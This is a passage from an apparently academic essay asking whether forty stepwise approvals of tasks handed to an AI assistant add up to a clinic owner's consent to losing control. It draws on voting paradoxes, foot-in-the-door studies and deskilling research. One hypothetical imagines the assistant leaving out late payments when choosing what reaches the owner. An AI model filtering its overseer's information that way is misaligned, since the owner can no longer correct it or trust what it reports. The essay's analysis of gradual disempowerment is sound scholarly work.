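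Lanius replies that a verdict reports a fact but also declares someone's legal position and, in hard cases, makes new law. A judge who held that the assistant had substantial control by the thirtieth handover would partly be deciding what counts as substantial control, and could do so honestly. Lanius also thinks that vague laws are useful because they save lawmakers time, leave unforeseen cases to judges, and may spare those judges from having to apply an arbitrary number.

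When judges decide such cases, they can consider what a rule is for. In 1951 an English appeal court had to decide whether a chicken coop was a "vehicle". Lawrence Burr had fitted it with iron wheels and pulled it along a road behind his tractor, and the law required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres. The magistrates had acquitted him, but the appeal court disagreed, partly because the rule was meant to protect road surfaces, which iron wheels damage. A court could interpret "substantial control" the same way. If the clause was meant to ensure that the owner could correct the assistant's mistakes, the choice of which matters reach her (35) would count for much more than the supplies (15).

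Waldron (2016), in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, also sees merit in open-ended standards, which may show people more respect than exact rules do because they require people to think about how to act. But such standards work best when the people following them can be expected to apply them as officials and judges later would. The clinic doesn't fit this condition well. The company gains from every handover, so it would probably accept more AI control before calling it substantial than the owner or a judge would.

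Replacing the phrase with a number wouldn't remove the difficulty. Raffman (2016), in *Vagueness in Law: Placing the Blame Where It's Due*, argues that the trouble comes from having to draw sharp lines through gradual change, not from vague words. A limit of twenty handovers would be clear, but it would still treat two almost identical clinics differently. Silk, in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, argues that theories of vagueness have fewer consequences for legal practice than people often think. The choice among the four may matter less here too, since a judge could accept any of them and reach the same verdict on the clinic.

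### Settling the line by agreement or convention

People can also settle a vague boundary before any dispute arises. Dougherty (2016), in *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, imagines a neighbourhood with no custom about noisy parties. Making noise is clearly all right at 8pm and clearly wrong at 3am, but there may be no fact about whether it is permissible at 11.30pm. If all the residents agree that parties may be noisy until midnight and no later, noise at 11.30pm becomes permissible. The residents don't have to discover where the line was, because they have normative powers, meaning they can give up claims against each other and take on new duties.

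This also answers the complaint that there was no occasion to ask. The owner and the company could have agreed at the start that twenty handovers would count as a transfer of control and require a new decision. The number would have been arbitrary, as midnight is, but they would have known when to ask, which they couldn't tell from the word "control" alone.

Dougherty thinks a convention can have the same effect without a meeting. One resident happens to stop her party at midnight, others copy her, and eventually everyone does it. If the neighbours only grudgingly put up with the noise, nothing has changed morally. But if they all come to accept midnight as the way things are done there, and everyone knows that they accept it, they have given up any claim to object.

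Silence can count as acceptance too. In another of Dougherty's cases, Jones knows that people have long been taking a short cut across her estate. She could easily object but never does, and eventually they gain a right to cross. The company might compare Jones to the clinic's owner, who watched the assistant work for two years without protest. But Jones knows about the path, whereas the owner is more like a landowner who lets forty people each cross a different corner of her estate and never notices that their paths join into a road.

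Dougherty puts limits on what conventions can do. An unjust convention may fail to change anyone's duties. Also, people can settle by convention that an act is permissible only if the doubt about it comes from claims they can give up. The owner can give up her claim to run her clinic, but not her patients' claims to proper care.

A majority also can't give up a minority's claims. Most clinic owners might come to regard forty handovers as normal, and Dougherty remarks that people are liable to see common behaviour as morally acceptable. But an owner who openly objects would keep her claim, unless she also accepts that the majority's view should settle such matters. A further risk, which Dougherty doesn't discuss, is that a convention meant to stop a gradual slide can itself move a little at a time, because once everyone accepts midnight, ten past midnight seems hardly worth arguing about.

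## How earlier handovers change the consent given to later ones

The company's argument begins with the claim that the owner consented to each of the forty handovers. She read and approved all forty descriptions, but some of those approvals may be worth less than others. When she approved the budget (40), she had fewer staff and less recent practice at running the office than when she approved the diary (1), and she had got used to saying yes. The assistant had also been choosing which matters reached her since handover 35.

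### Drifting into a big change

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in *Big Decisions* (2006) that decision theory works for middle-sized decisions but struggles with very small and very big ones. She had set out the idea two decades earlier in *Opting*, which explains what makes a personal decision big. When people make such a decision, they know that it is likely to change their beliefs and values and that they can't reverse it without consequences they couldn't bear. They also keep thinking about the option they rejected, and may judge their lives against it. Ullmann-Margalit calls this opting and gives the example of Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved.

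People who drift make a change just as big through a series of small steps. They know they are making decisions, but they don't think of any of them as big, and they see only in retrospect that the steps settled how their lives would go. In Ullmann-Margalit's examples from fiction, Effi Briest drifts into a brief affair with catastrophic results, while Anna Karenina opts for hers. The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann described people who became locked into a career or a marriage this way, and reported a study in which lawbreakers had never decided, at any stage, to pursue a life of crime.

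When someone drifts into an outcome, we can check whether she decided on it by looking for the option she rejected. Edward VIII, for example, decided against keeping the throne. The clinic's owner decided against paying small bills herself at handover 22 and against reading job applications at handover 29. But nobody ever asked her to choose between running her own clinic and giving that up, so none of her forty decisions was about the total.

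Ullmann-Margalit adds that some drifters deceive themselves by ignoring signs, visible to an informed onlooker, that the first step leads to a course they can't reverse. If the owner avoided counting her handovers because she guessed what the count would show, she has less to complain about. But she still hasn't consented to the total, just as a tenant who leaves her landlord's letters unopened hasn't agreed to a new lease clause proposed in one of them, though she may be to blame for missing it.

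Small steps can also change what a person wants. A note in *Big Decisions* describes a man who put off having children because he didn't want to become boring, like his friends who were parents. He eventually had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. It is hard to say whether he chose correctly, because his earlier and later selves would disagree. An owner who had gradually stopped caring about supplies and budgets might likewise be glad of the total, and her earlier self would have no obvious right to overrule her. But the clinic's owner isn't glad of it, and her values seem to have stayed much the same while her circumstances changed.

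### The railway at Ithaca

The economist Alfred Kahn described a similar problem in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966). In the 1950s, the passenger train was the only way to reach Ithaca, New York, in all weathers. It was also slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway didn't earn enough to continue and closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of its commuters (Futility Closet, *A Closed Road*, 2016).

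Everyone who drove to Ithaca on a fine day assumed that the train would still be running when it snowed, but enough of those drives ended the service. To test whether the closure was a mistake, Kahn proposed finding out how much each resident would have pledged every year to keep the train available. Suppose the line cost $400,000 a year and 10,000 residents would each have pledged $50, or $500,000 in all. If they each bought only $30 worth of tickets, the railway would have taken in $300,000 and closed. The residents could buy tickets, but nobody offered them a way to pay for keeping the train available in case they needed it.

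Kahn thought a customer could be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts in which he exercises his sovereignty." He claimed only that if a hundred people each choose the car and the train disappears as a result, their choices don't show whether they would have voted to close the line or keep it. Likewise, the owner's forty approvals don't show whether she would have approved the total.

*Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982) describes the same pattern in ecology. Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland between 1950 and 1970 through the conversion of hundreds of small plots. Nobody planned this, and Odum thought the public would probably have chosen to preserve the marshes if asked. He also wrote that the people of Ithaca "decided" to end their train service (the quotation marks are his).

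Suppose a clinic owner hands a receptionist's work to an AI assistant in small steps, each taking an hour or two out of the receptionist's week. The owner can easily agree to the early handovers because the receptionist will be there if the assistant fails. After fifteen or so, the receptionist has too little left to do and finds another job, which no description of the handovers had mentioned. From then on, the owner is choosing between the assistant and doing the work herself, although the requests look just like the earlier ones.

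Unlike a traveller to Ithaca, who could not have saved the train by buying one more ticket, the owner made all forty choices and could have kept the receptionist on. So she bears more responsibility for losing her alternative than any one traveller did. The comparison fits better if we consider every clinic at once. When most clinics use assistants, colleges stop training receptionists and agencies stop supplying them, and an owner who would like to go back can't keep that whole trade alive on her own. (Group decisions bring a further problem, since one vote can change who wins the next.)

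### One yes after another

An early handover might also make the owner more willing to agree to a later one. Salespeople have long believed that customers who grant a small favour are more likely to grant a large one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested this in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), which named the effect the foot-in-the-door technique.

In their first experiment, a caller telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked them eight questions about the soaps they used. Three days later the same caller asked them to let five or six men come to the house for two hours and list every household product in their cupboards. Of 36 women who had answered the questions, 19 (53%) agreed, compared with 8 of 36 women (22%) who hadn't been called before. In a third group, the first call only introduced the caller and the organisation, and 28% agreed to the visit, so familiarity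 doesn't explain much of the difference. In a fourth group, the women agreed to answer questions but the caller didn't ask any, and 33% later agreed to the visit.

In the second experiment, researchers went door to door asking people to put up a big, ugly sign on their front lawn that read "Drive Carefully". Of those who had not been asked for anything before, 17% agreed. Among those who had earlier accepted a three-inch sign about safe driving, 76% agreed. Nearly half of those who had earlier signed a petition about keeping California beautiful also agreed, even though the topic and the task were different and another person made the second request. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who do one such favour may start to see themselves as the kind of person who does them.

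Later research found a weaker effect. In 1983, Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled fifteen years of studies and found a real but small effect, with nearly half of the studies showing no effect or the opposite one. Ferguson (2024), in a much larger meta-analysis of how past moral behaviour affects later behaviour, put the effect at 0.44 standard deviations for requests to help others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.59. By a standard conversion, an effect of that size would raise agreement from 22% to about 39%, compared with 53% in the first experiment. The writer Yu-kai Chou reports a direct replication in Poland and Ukraine that found the effect in one country in 2003 and in neither by 2013.

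None of these studies involved AI, and most of the requests were for help with a good cause. The owner was buying a service that saved her time, so she may have felt little of the pull that the women in Palo Alto felt. But a weak pull can still matter when there are forty requests. Suppose she would have refused each handover with a probability of 10% if she had come to it fresh. The chance that she approves all forty is then

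0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 1.5%.

If having said yes before cuts the chance of refusal to 5%, the chance of forty approvals in a row rises to

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%.

A bias that changes her answer only one time in twenty makes her almost nine times as likely to give all forty approvals. This is a reason to be careful about treating the company's file as forty independent judgments in its favour.

The technique gives little reason to call any single approval invalid. The owner knew what each task was, and she was as competent as ever. At most, the technique made her approvals slightly less voluntary. Nearly half of the women who had answered questions about soap still refused to let the men in, and the rest agreed without any threat or bribe. A friendly shop assistant influences customers in a similar way, and their purchases are still valid. The owner may also have approved handover 23 because handover 22 had gone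 well, which is learning from experience but would look the same to an observer as the effect of the technique.

### Getting used to approving

Programmers' use of Claude Code gives some evidence about habit. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that people who had used the agent about 750 times let it act without step-by-step approval in more than 40 percent of sessions, roughly twice the share among new users.

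Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, during about 9 percent of its turns compared with about 5 percent for new users, which suggests that they are still paying attention. Anthropic explains that people move from approving each action beforehand to watching the work and intervening when something looks wrong. A beginner who approves every command has little need to interrupt.

These figures compare people with different amounts of experience, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been unusually keen from the start. The software also requires approval by default, so part of the rise may come from users who always wanted fewer approval requests and eventually changed the setting.

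Someone who turns off step-by-step approval gives one broad consent in place of many narrow ones. That consent can be valid, like the owner's consent to paying small bills. An experienced user also knows better than a beginner what the agent is likely to do. This kind of habit makes the user's consent no less voluntary and the user no less competent to give it. The user knows less about particular actions, but consent to a type of action doesn't require that knowledge.

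The owner's habit is more of a problem because each of her approvals gave the assistant a new kind of power. If she read the first ten descriptions closely and skimmed the last ten, she knew less about the handovers that mattered most. Skimming doesn't cancel her consent to an ordinary task that was honestly described, just as a customer who skims a menu still consents to the meal she orders. But it makes her less likely to have considered what the new task would do in combination with the old ones. Asking her afresh is also difficult, since too many requests can wear people out.

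The owner was also less able than the programmers to monitor the work instead of approving it. A programmer can see the code change and run it to find out whether it works. After handover 35, the owner saw mostly what the assistant passed on to her about its work.

### Losing the ability to do the work

A 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*) suggests that people can lose some of their skill within months of handing part of a job to AI. Four centres had introduced AI that highlights possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The researchers looked at examinations done with the AI off and measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

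In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it, or 22.4%. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. All nineteen doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

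The researchers compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed in between. The centres carried out far more colonoscopies in the second period, and busy doctors may look less carefully. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, lower than the rate before AI was introduced. This could mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and sex. They also didn't follow the doctors long enough to learn whether the skill would come back. One study of nineteen doctors is too little to establish how common such losses are, but it shows a plausible loss in people who had strong reasons to maintain their skills.

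The owner is still competent to consent after she loses a skill, just as patients can consent to operations they could never perform. She can understand what it means to hand over a budget long after she has forgotten how to draw one up. But the loss affects her consent in two ways. She is less able to tell whether the assistant is doing the work well, so she has less of the information she needs. Refusing is also harder, because she would have to do a job she is no longer good at. She may not notice either change. A doctor doesn't see the polyps she misses, and an owner who hasn't drawn up a budget for a year has had no chance to find out that she would now struggle with it.

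Her consent became less voluntary as refusing became harder, but it is probably still valid. A woman who sells her car and then has to take taxis still agrees to each ride. It would be different if the taxi company had bought her car to leave her without one and then raised its fares. The clinic's company did nothing so deliberate, but it profited from every handover that made the next one harder to refuse, and it could foresee this better than the owner could.

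Handover 35 had a more direct effect on the budget handover, and none of these studies measured anything like it. When the owner handed over the budget, she relied on what she had heard about the clinic in recent weeks, and the assistant had chosen what she heard. If it had left out a run of late payments because it rated them as minor, she would have handed over the clinic's money without knowing it was in trouble. Her consent would have been free and competent but badly informed. The first thirty-four consents can't have this defect, since the assistant was not yet choosing what reached her.

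This is a problem for the company's best reply to the two-drug case, which was that the owner's last consent covered the whole result. That reply depends most on the last consent, which the owner gave when she was most used to saying yes, had lost the most alternatives, and knew the least about the clinic firsthand.

### The case for small steps

The company can answer that the owner also knew far more about the assistant by then, because she had watched it do thirty-nine jobs. If it had asked for all forty powers on the first morning, she would have seen the whole list without knowing whether it could even keep a diary.

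Charles Lindblom made the classic case for proceeding in small steps in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He thought that good administrators compare a few policies that differ only slightly from the present one, and that nobody could follow the textbook method of listing their values, surveying every possible policy and picking the best for a complicated problem. Administrators who take small steps learn from earlier ones what the next is likely to do, and they don't have to predict the effects of a large change. They can often correct a mistake quickly because they never expected any one step to settle the matter.

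Lindblom also argued that people often can't rank their values in the abstract, and find out what they care about by choosing between actual policies. On the first day the owner could hardly have said how much control of her clinic she would trade for ten free hours a week, but by handover 20 she had some experience of giving up control and of having more free time.

In the chapter *Second-Order Decisions*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2023) treats small steps as one of several strategies for making decisions easier, along with following a rule, tossing a coin and delegating to someone else. He says people should choose among them by weighing the burden of making decisions against the harm mistakes would do. Small steps suit someone who lacks reliable information and has good reason to fear unexpected harm, such as a woman who takes evening classes to find out whether she is really interested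 in law.

Sunstein supports this with computer experiments by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who asked people to improve life in a simulated region by drilling wells, immunising children or taking better care of cattle. Most eventually caused a calamity because they didn't foresee how one intervention would affect everything else. The few who succeeded took small, reversible steps and watched what happened.

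Ullmann-Margalit doubts that anyone can make a big decision rationally in the ordinary sense, because people can't know beforehand how they will see the world after the change. So she thinks it is reasonable to break the decision into smaller steps where possible. An academic with an offer from a country she has never visited might first teach there for a term, then bring her family for a year, and only then decide whether to move. If Ullmann-Margalit is right, consenting to all forty powers in a single request would not have been ideal either, because the owner would have known in outline what she was agreeing to but very little about what it would be like.

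She learned a good deal from thirty-nine successes in a row, but less than a perfect record suggests. If each handover were a fair test of the assistant, a failure rate of 7.4% would produce such a run only one time in twenty (0.926³⁹ ≈ 0.05), so she could be fairly confident that the true rate was below about 7%. The record is weaker evidence about the fortieth task, drawing up a budget, because that is not much like earlier tasks such as ordering gloves.

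The owner learned from thirty-nine good results how well the assistant did its jobs. She learned much less about how the clinic would cope without it, because she never tried running it that way, and she could still know almost as little about that as she did on the first day.

### Whether the steps stay reversible

The defence of small steps depends on being able to correct or undo mistakes, as Lindblom's official and Dörner's successful players could.

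Suppose the assistant is equally likely to be good or bad for the clinic. Each handover gains the owner $1,000 if it is good and loses her $1,000 if it is bad, unless she takes the handover back, in which case she loses almost nothing. If she makes all forty at once and can't undo them, she stands to gain or lose $40,000 with equal probability, so her expected gain is zero. If she goes step by step and can undo everything, she keeps the gains and escapes the losses, and her expected gain is

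½ × $40,000 = $20,000.

Now suppose she can't undo anything. If trouble shows up after the first handover, she stops there and loses $1,000, so her expected gain is still $19,500. But if it shows up only after the thirtieth, she has lost $30,000 by then, and her expected gain falls to

½ × $40,000 − ½ × $30,000 = $5,000.

Even if the owner can't go back, going slowly protects her well against problems that appear early, such as a badly kept diary, which she would notice in the first week. For problems that appear late, she needs to be able to reverse her steps. She would discover that nobody was left who could run the office only when she tried to take the work back, and by then it would be too late to have stopped at handover 10.

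The evidence on reversibility is mixed. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, and experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it more often than beginners did, so they seem to have kept their ability to control it. The railway at Ithaca shows that an alternative can disappear because people use it too little. After the AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it, 648 out of 1,382, but their detection rate fell anyway. If the AI caused the drop, even a lot of unaided practice wasn't enough to preserve their skill.

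The owner's legal right to end the contract doesn't solve this problem. Sunstein points out that people who delegate usually keep the power to take the job back, and that a delegate who knows this may behave better. But a company has less fear of losing a customer when it knows she can't manage without it.

Sunstein also grants that small steps, such as one more cigarette or one more drink after dinner, can end as badly as the self-torturer's did. Magazines offer trial subscriptions because sellers know that people like steps without commitment. The recommended strategy for such cases is a rule set in advance, or a presumption that gives way only on special occasions.

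The defence therefore fits someone who takes small steps on purpose better than someone who drifts. Ullmann-Margalit's academic knows from the start that she may be moving abroad, and uses the trial term to prepare for a decision she still intends to make. She does make it, though it may no longer feel momentous by then. The clinic's owner took the same kind of steps with no decision planned at the end. If she had gone on to consent to the total, her experience could have made that consent better informed than any she might have given on the first morning.

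She could have kept the choice open with a rule, such as never handing over a job unless somebody at the clinic could still do it. The rule would have cost her money, because she would have been paying a receptionist partly for work that the assistant did, much as the people of Ithaca would have had to pay for trains they seldom took.

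## Majorities that approve every handover and a total nobody voted for

The clinic's owner made all forty handovers herself, so we could examine one person's consent. Many handovers are instead put to a vote among business partners, councillors or a whole electorate. Each handover may then win a majority even though no voter wants all of them.

### Thirteen partners and three handovers

Suppose thirteen partners own the clinic. They vote on giving the assistant the email, the bills, and the choice of which matters reach them. A ballot marked YYN means yes to the email and the bills and no to the third handover. The partners vote like this:

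| Ballot | YYY | YYN | YNY | NYY | YNN | NYN | NNY | NNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The email handover passes by seven votes (3 + 3 + 1) to six, and so do the other two, but no partner voted for all three.

Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) named this result in *The paradox of multiple elections*, and the numbers come from their example of an election for president, senator and representative. With an odd number of voters, the paradox requires at least three proposals. Two majorities of seven among thirteen people must share a member, because 7 + 7 is 14, but three majorities needn't have a member common to all three.

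With forty handovers the gap can be much wider. Suppose forty people each approve 21 of them, spread so that every handover gets 21 votes. All forty pass by 21 to 19, although each person wanted to refuse 19. For every handover to pass, more than half of all the votes must be yes, so the average voter must want more than half of the handovers. But some voters can want none. In another example from Brams and colleagues, adapted here to four handovers, eight voters each approve three of the four and three voters reject everything. If a different two of the eight reject each handover, all four pass by 6 to 5, yet the most common ballot is no to everything.

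### What happened in Los Angeles

In 1990, voters in Los Angeles County voted on 28 statewide propositions, on subjects from child care to term limits. Brams and colleagues examined about 1.8 million of their ballots. Eleven propositions passed in the county and seventeen failed, and nobody had voted for the winning side on all 28.

The researchers acknowledge that this is not very surprising. There are about 268 million ways to answer 28 yes-or-no questions, so nobody would have chosen more than 99% of them even if every voter had given a different set of answers. Forty handovers allow more than a trillion combinations. The fact that nobody voted for a long list of results is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that anything went wrong.

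Voting yes on everything is a less arbitrary combination, since someone who likes AI might approve every handover. But only 0.20% of the Los Angeles voters, roughly 3,600 people, voted yes on all 28 propositions. Votes on AI might be more consistent than votes on such a mixed list.

Three environmental bond issues on the same ballot are better evidence, because they allowed only eight combinations of yes and no. The county approved two and rejected one, a combination that fewer than 6% of voters had chosen. By comparison, 26% voted yes on all three and 25% voted no on all three. Votes in Congress can have similar results. In 1993 the House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, though only 18% of members voted for both.

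### Compromises and results that nobody wants

Brams and colleagues stress that a package nobody voted for is only nobody's first choice, so some voters may still find it acceptable. Nine of the thirteen partners each wanted two of the three handovers, and all three may have been their second choice.

We can make this more exact by scoring the packages. Each ballot gives a package one point for every handover on which they agree and takes away one for every disagreement. The package of all three handovers gets one point from each of the nine partners who wanted two of them, loses one for each of the three who wanted only one, and loses three for the partner who wanted none:

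9 − 3 − 3 = 3.

No other package scores as high, and refusing everything scores −3. Brams and colleagues prove that voting issue by issue always produces the package with the highest score. So if the partners care equally about every handover, the total is the best compromise available.

They may not care equally. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003), in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, consider three voters whose ballots are YYN, YNY and NYY. All three proposals pass by two to one, yet all three voters may prefer that none had passed. Suppose each gains $1,000 from each handover they supported and loses $3,000 from the one they opposed. Each of them ends up with

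$1,000 + $1,000 − $3,000 = −$1,000.

These voters have separable preferences, which means that whether each of them wants a proposal to pass doesn't depend on what happens to the other proposals. This makes voting issue by issue safer, because people can answer each question without guessing the answers to the rest. It can still go wrong, as it does here, because the ballots don't record how much each voter cares about each proposal.

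Handovers to AI often won't be separable. Someone may be happy for AI either to decide benefit claims or to hear the appeals, as long as a person does the other. At the clinic, the email and the bills each provided a check on fake invoices, so a sensible partner might hand over either job but not both.

Suppose a hundred partners vote on those two jobs at the same time. Forty want to hand over only the email, forty want to hand over only the bills, and twenty want to hand over both. The first eighty would rather hand over either job alone, or neither, than have one assistant do both. Each handover passes by 60 to 40, so the assistant gets both jobs, the result that eighty partners like least. *A Problem with Referendums* (Lacy and Niou, 2000) shows that voting on issues like these can select a package that would lose a head-to-head vote against every other, as this one would.

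According to Hodge's *Separable Preferences and Referendum Elections*, separable preferences are rare and sensitive to small changes. For example, a vote on two handovers has four possible results, which can be ranked in 24 ways, and only eight of those rankings are separable. With three handovers, 384 of 40,320 rankings are separable, or about 1%. But people don't choose their rankings at random, and many handovers are unrelated to each other.

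The hundred partners would have avoided this result by voting on one job at a time. Once the email handover had passed, all eighty would have voted against adding the bills. Lacy and Niou find that voting in sequence or letting voters trade votes rules out the worst results of this kind. This is a good argument for making handovers one after another, if the voters know what has already passed.

It doesn't rule out every bad result, though. Xia, Conitzer and Lang, in *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, study voters who know each other's preferences and plan ahead perfectly. With ten yes-or-no issues and at least 201 voters, the result can still be a package that every voter ranks below 969 of the other 1,023 possible packages. The researchers constructed this worst case to prove a theorem, and real votes may seldom come near it.

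Another solution is to put connected issues into one question. Many American states limit each ballot initiative to one subject. According to a summary by the University of Virginia School of Law, Robert Cooter and Michael Gilbert propose letting a single initiative combine two measures if voters' support for one depends on whether the other becomes law. By that test, the partners could have voted on the email and the bills together.

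### Where a chain of majority votes can lead

Voting in sequence also gives power to whoever chooses the next proposal. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three voters and four policies. The policies could be ways to run a town hall. Under *z* the staff run it, *y* and *x* are mixed arrangements, and under *w* AI makes most of the decisions.

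| Voter | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | *z* | *w* | *x* | *y* |
| Ben | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
| Cal | *y* | *z* | *w* | *x* |

The town starts at *z*, and the mayor wants *w*. She first proposes *y*, which Ben and Cal prefer to *z*. Then she proposes *x*, which Ann and Ben prefer to *y*. Finally she proposes *w*, which Ann and Cal prefer to *x*. Three majority votes have taken the town from *z* to *w*, although all three voters prefer *z* to *w*.

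In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), McKelvey proved that such chains can lead from almost any option to almost any other. His *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended the result to a much wider range of preferences. Feld, Grofman and Miller set out the theorem's conditions in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (1989). The options must differ in at least two respects, such as how much AI decides and how much the system costs. There must be no option that survives a vote against every other, which is almost always the case when options differ in two or more respects. Voters must compare each proposal only with the current arrangement and act on even the slightest preference. The person who sets the agenda must know what the voters want and be free to make any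 number of proposals, as different from each other as she likes.

If the only question is how much to hand over, majorities will stop approving handovers at the middle voter's ideal total. Suppose five voters have ideal totals of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 40 handovers, and each likes a total less the further it is from their ideal. They will approve the fifteenth handover by three to two and reject the sixteenth by the same margin.

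Small steps also limit the mayor. Feld and colleagues show that the more evenly voters' favourite options balance around a centre, the longer a chain of votes must be to lead away from it, and the more wildly it must swing back and forth. Leading voters away is especially hard if each proposal can move only a short distance. Forty handovers that each add a little more AI all move in the same direction, so they don't look much like such a chain. McKelvey's theorem is a better warning about an agenda setter who can combine handovers with other things. Ali and colleagues find that someone who can attach payments to proposals and adjust them after each vote can get her favourite policy by majority vote in as few as three rounds.

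Voters may be unable to stop the plan even if they foresee it. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal know that the mayor has exactly three proposals to make. If they reject *y* in the first vote, she can use the other two to move the town to *y* and then *x*. Accepting *y* leads to *w* instead. Ann and Cal prefer *w* to *x*, so they vote for *y*.

The mayor succeeds only if the voting ends. If anyone else could call a fourth vote, between *w* and *z*, the town would return to *z* by three votes to none. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work showing that unlimited chances to reconsider severely constrain an agenda setter. A handover that nobody can undo takes away those chances, much as a deadline does.

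### Different majorities for different steps

Even without an agenda setter, a public can approve a series of steps that leads to an outcome most of it opposed. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, imagines a vote on street cameras. A moderate plan would install cameras and reuse the tapes every day. The full plan would add face recognition and a permanent archive. If cost didn't matter, 20% of voters would want no cameras, 20% would want only the moderate plan, and 60% would want the full plan. But 30% of the people in the last two groups think cameras cost too much.

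The full plan would fail at the start, with 0.7 × 60% = 42% of the vote. The moderate plan passes, because it also attracts people who want cameras but no face recognition:

0.7 × 20% + 0.7 × 60% = 56%.

Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection about cost disappears, and the full plan passes with 60%.

The two votes had different majorities. The 14% who wanted only the moderate plan voted for the cameras and then against face recognition. Another 18% voted against the cameras because of the cost, then voted for face recognition to get the most out of them. Only the 42% who had wanted the full plan from the start, and thought it worth the money, voted yes both times. So each step passed with help from people who had opposed the full plan.

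The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cost-Lowering Slippery Slopes as Multi-Peaked Preferences Slippery Slopes* traces the result to the 18%, who prefer either extreme to the moderate plan. If 30% wanted no cameras, 40% the moderate plan and 30% the full plan, and both outer groups preferred the moderate plan to the opposite extreme, the moderate plan would not lead to the full one. The moderates could vote with the full-plan group to install the cameras, then with the no-camera group to stop there.

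Volokh rejects the common argument that if we can stop now, we can stop later, because there is "a different 'we' involved". The people who want to stop after the first step may not have the votes when the second step comes. For example, a town that buys an AI system to answer residents' questions has already paid for it when somebody proposes that it should decide their claims too.

If the city held another vote after installing face recognition, 60% would vote to keep it. That support would be real, but it would not show that the public had wanted face recognition from the beginning. The first vote changed the choices open to the 18%, just as the clinic's early handovers changed the owner's choices by leaving her without a receptionist.

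A decision can also change who votes on later ones. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* gives the example of letting noncitizen immigrants vote, which could lead to further laws they favour. If a town's clerks are the main opponents of AI, each handover that replaces some of them may leave fewer people to vote against the next.

Volokh doesn't claim that a first step always leads to a second. The camera figures are hypothetical, a first step can rouse opposition to the second, and it is generally very hard to tell whether one law caused another. Volokh also thinks a constitutional limit on the second step can make people more willing to take the first. With a firm ban on face recognition, the 14% could have had their cameras without worrying about the second step.

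### People who never had a vote

The clinic's receptionist and patients had no vote on any of the forty handovers. Being affected by a decision doesn't automatically give someone a right to take part in it. Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), describes a woman who receives four marriage proposals. Her answer matters a great deal to all four men, but none of them gets a vote. In the same way, the receptionist can claim her notice period and final pay but has no veto over the assistant, and patients who liked her can't insist that the clinic keep her.

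The owner's approvals also didn't change her patients' claims to proper care. If the handovers only change what the clinic offers, and patients can go elsewhere, the handovers don't seem to bind anyone who didn't agree to them.

Suppose, however, that the town has ten clinics and they all adopt the same assistant. A patient who wants a person to handle her complaints can move to another clinic until the tenth one changes over. Every owner acted within their rights, but the patient now lives under an arrangement she never accepted and can't easily leave.

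Nozick described a similar process in arguing that a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. People separately hire agencies to protect them, one agency becomes dominant, and it eventually turns into a minimal state. Some residents never hired it. Nozick thought that if the agency stopped them from enforcing their rights themselves, it owed them compensation. So even in this very favourable account of private agreements, the customers' consent doesn't settle what the agency owes to everyone else. (Murray Rothbard objected, in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, that no existing state had arisen this way.)

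Nozick also imagined people in a minimal state raising money by selling shares in themselves. The Fraser Institute's *Redistribution and the Growth of the State* (2023) interprets the story as showing that a subtle expansion of government power inevitably violates rights. That claim seems too strong for a seller who understood the whole arrangement and could have refused it, but it is much more plausible for a child born afterwards, who sold nothing.

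Later generations can't vote on today's handovers, but they can't vote on today's roads or public debts either. If we needed their consent to everything that affects them, we could hardly do anything. They can usually repeal laws they inherit and dislike, but their complaint is much stronger if earlier handovers have removed the means of choosing again, as gradual disempowerment would. Philosophers disagree about what we owe to people who don't exist yet. But if we owe them the chance to govern themselves, it is hard to see how we could give that up for them, however many of us agreed.

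### The reply from representative government

Defenders of step-by-step approval can answer that nobody consents to the whole of what a government does either. In 1980, Americans elected a Republican president and Senate and a Democratic House. Brams and colleagues found that only 14.3% of congressional districts in states with a Senate race had chosen that combination, making it the fourth most common of the eight possible. Few people would call the government illegitimate for that reason. Nor does anyone vote on the whole of a country's laws, which legislators pass one at a time over many decades.

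I think this reply succeeds against anyone who says that a total is illegitimate just because no majority voted for it. But it doesn't support the company's argument, because it justifies the total by a fair procedure and not by the public's consent. A person who votes against a tax may have to pay it, but she hasn't agreed to it. Separate votes may be enough if the public version of the argument concludes only that the total is binding, but they don't show that the public chose it.

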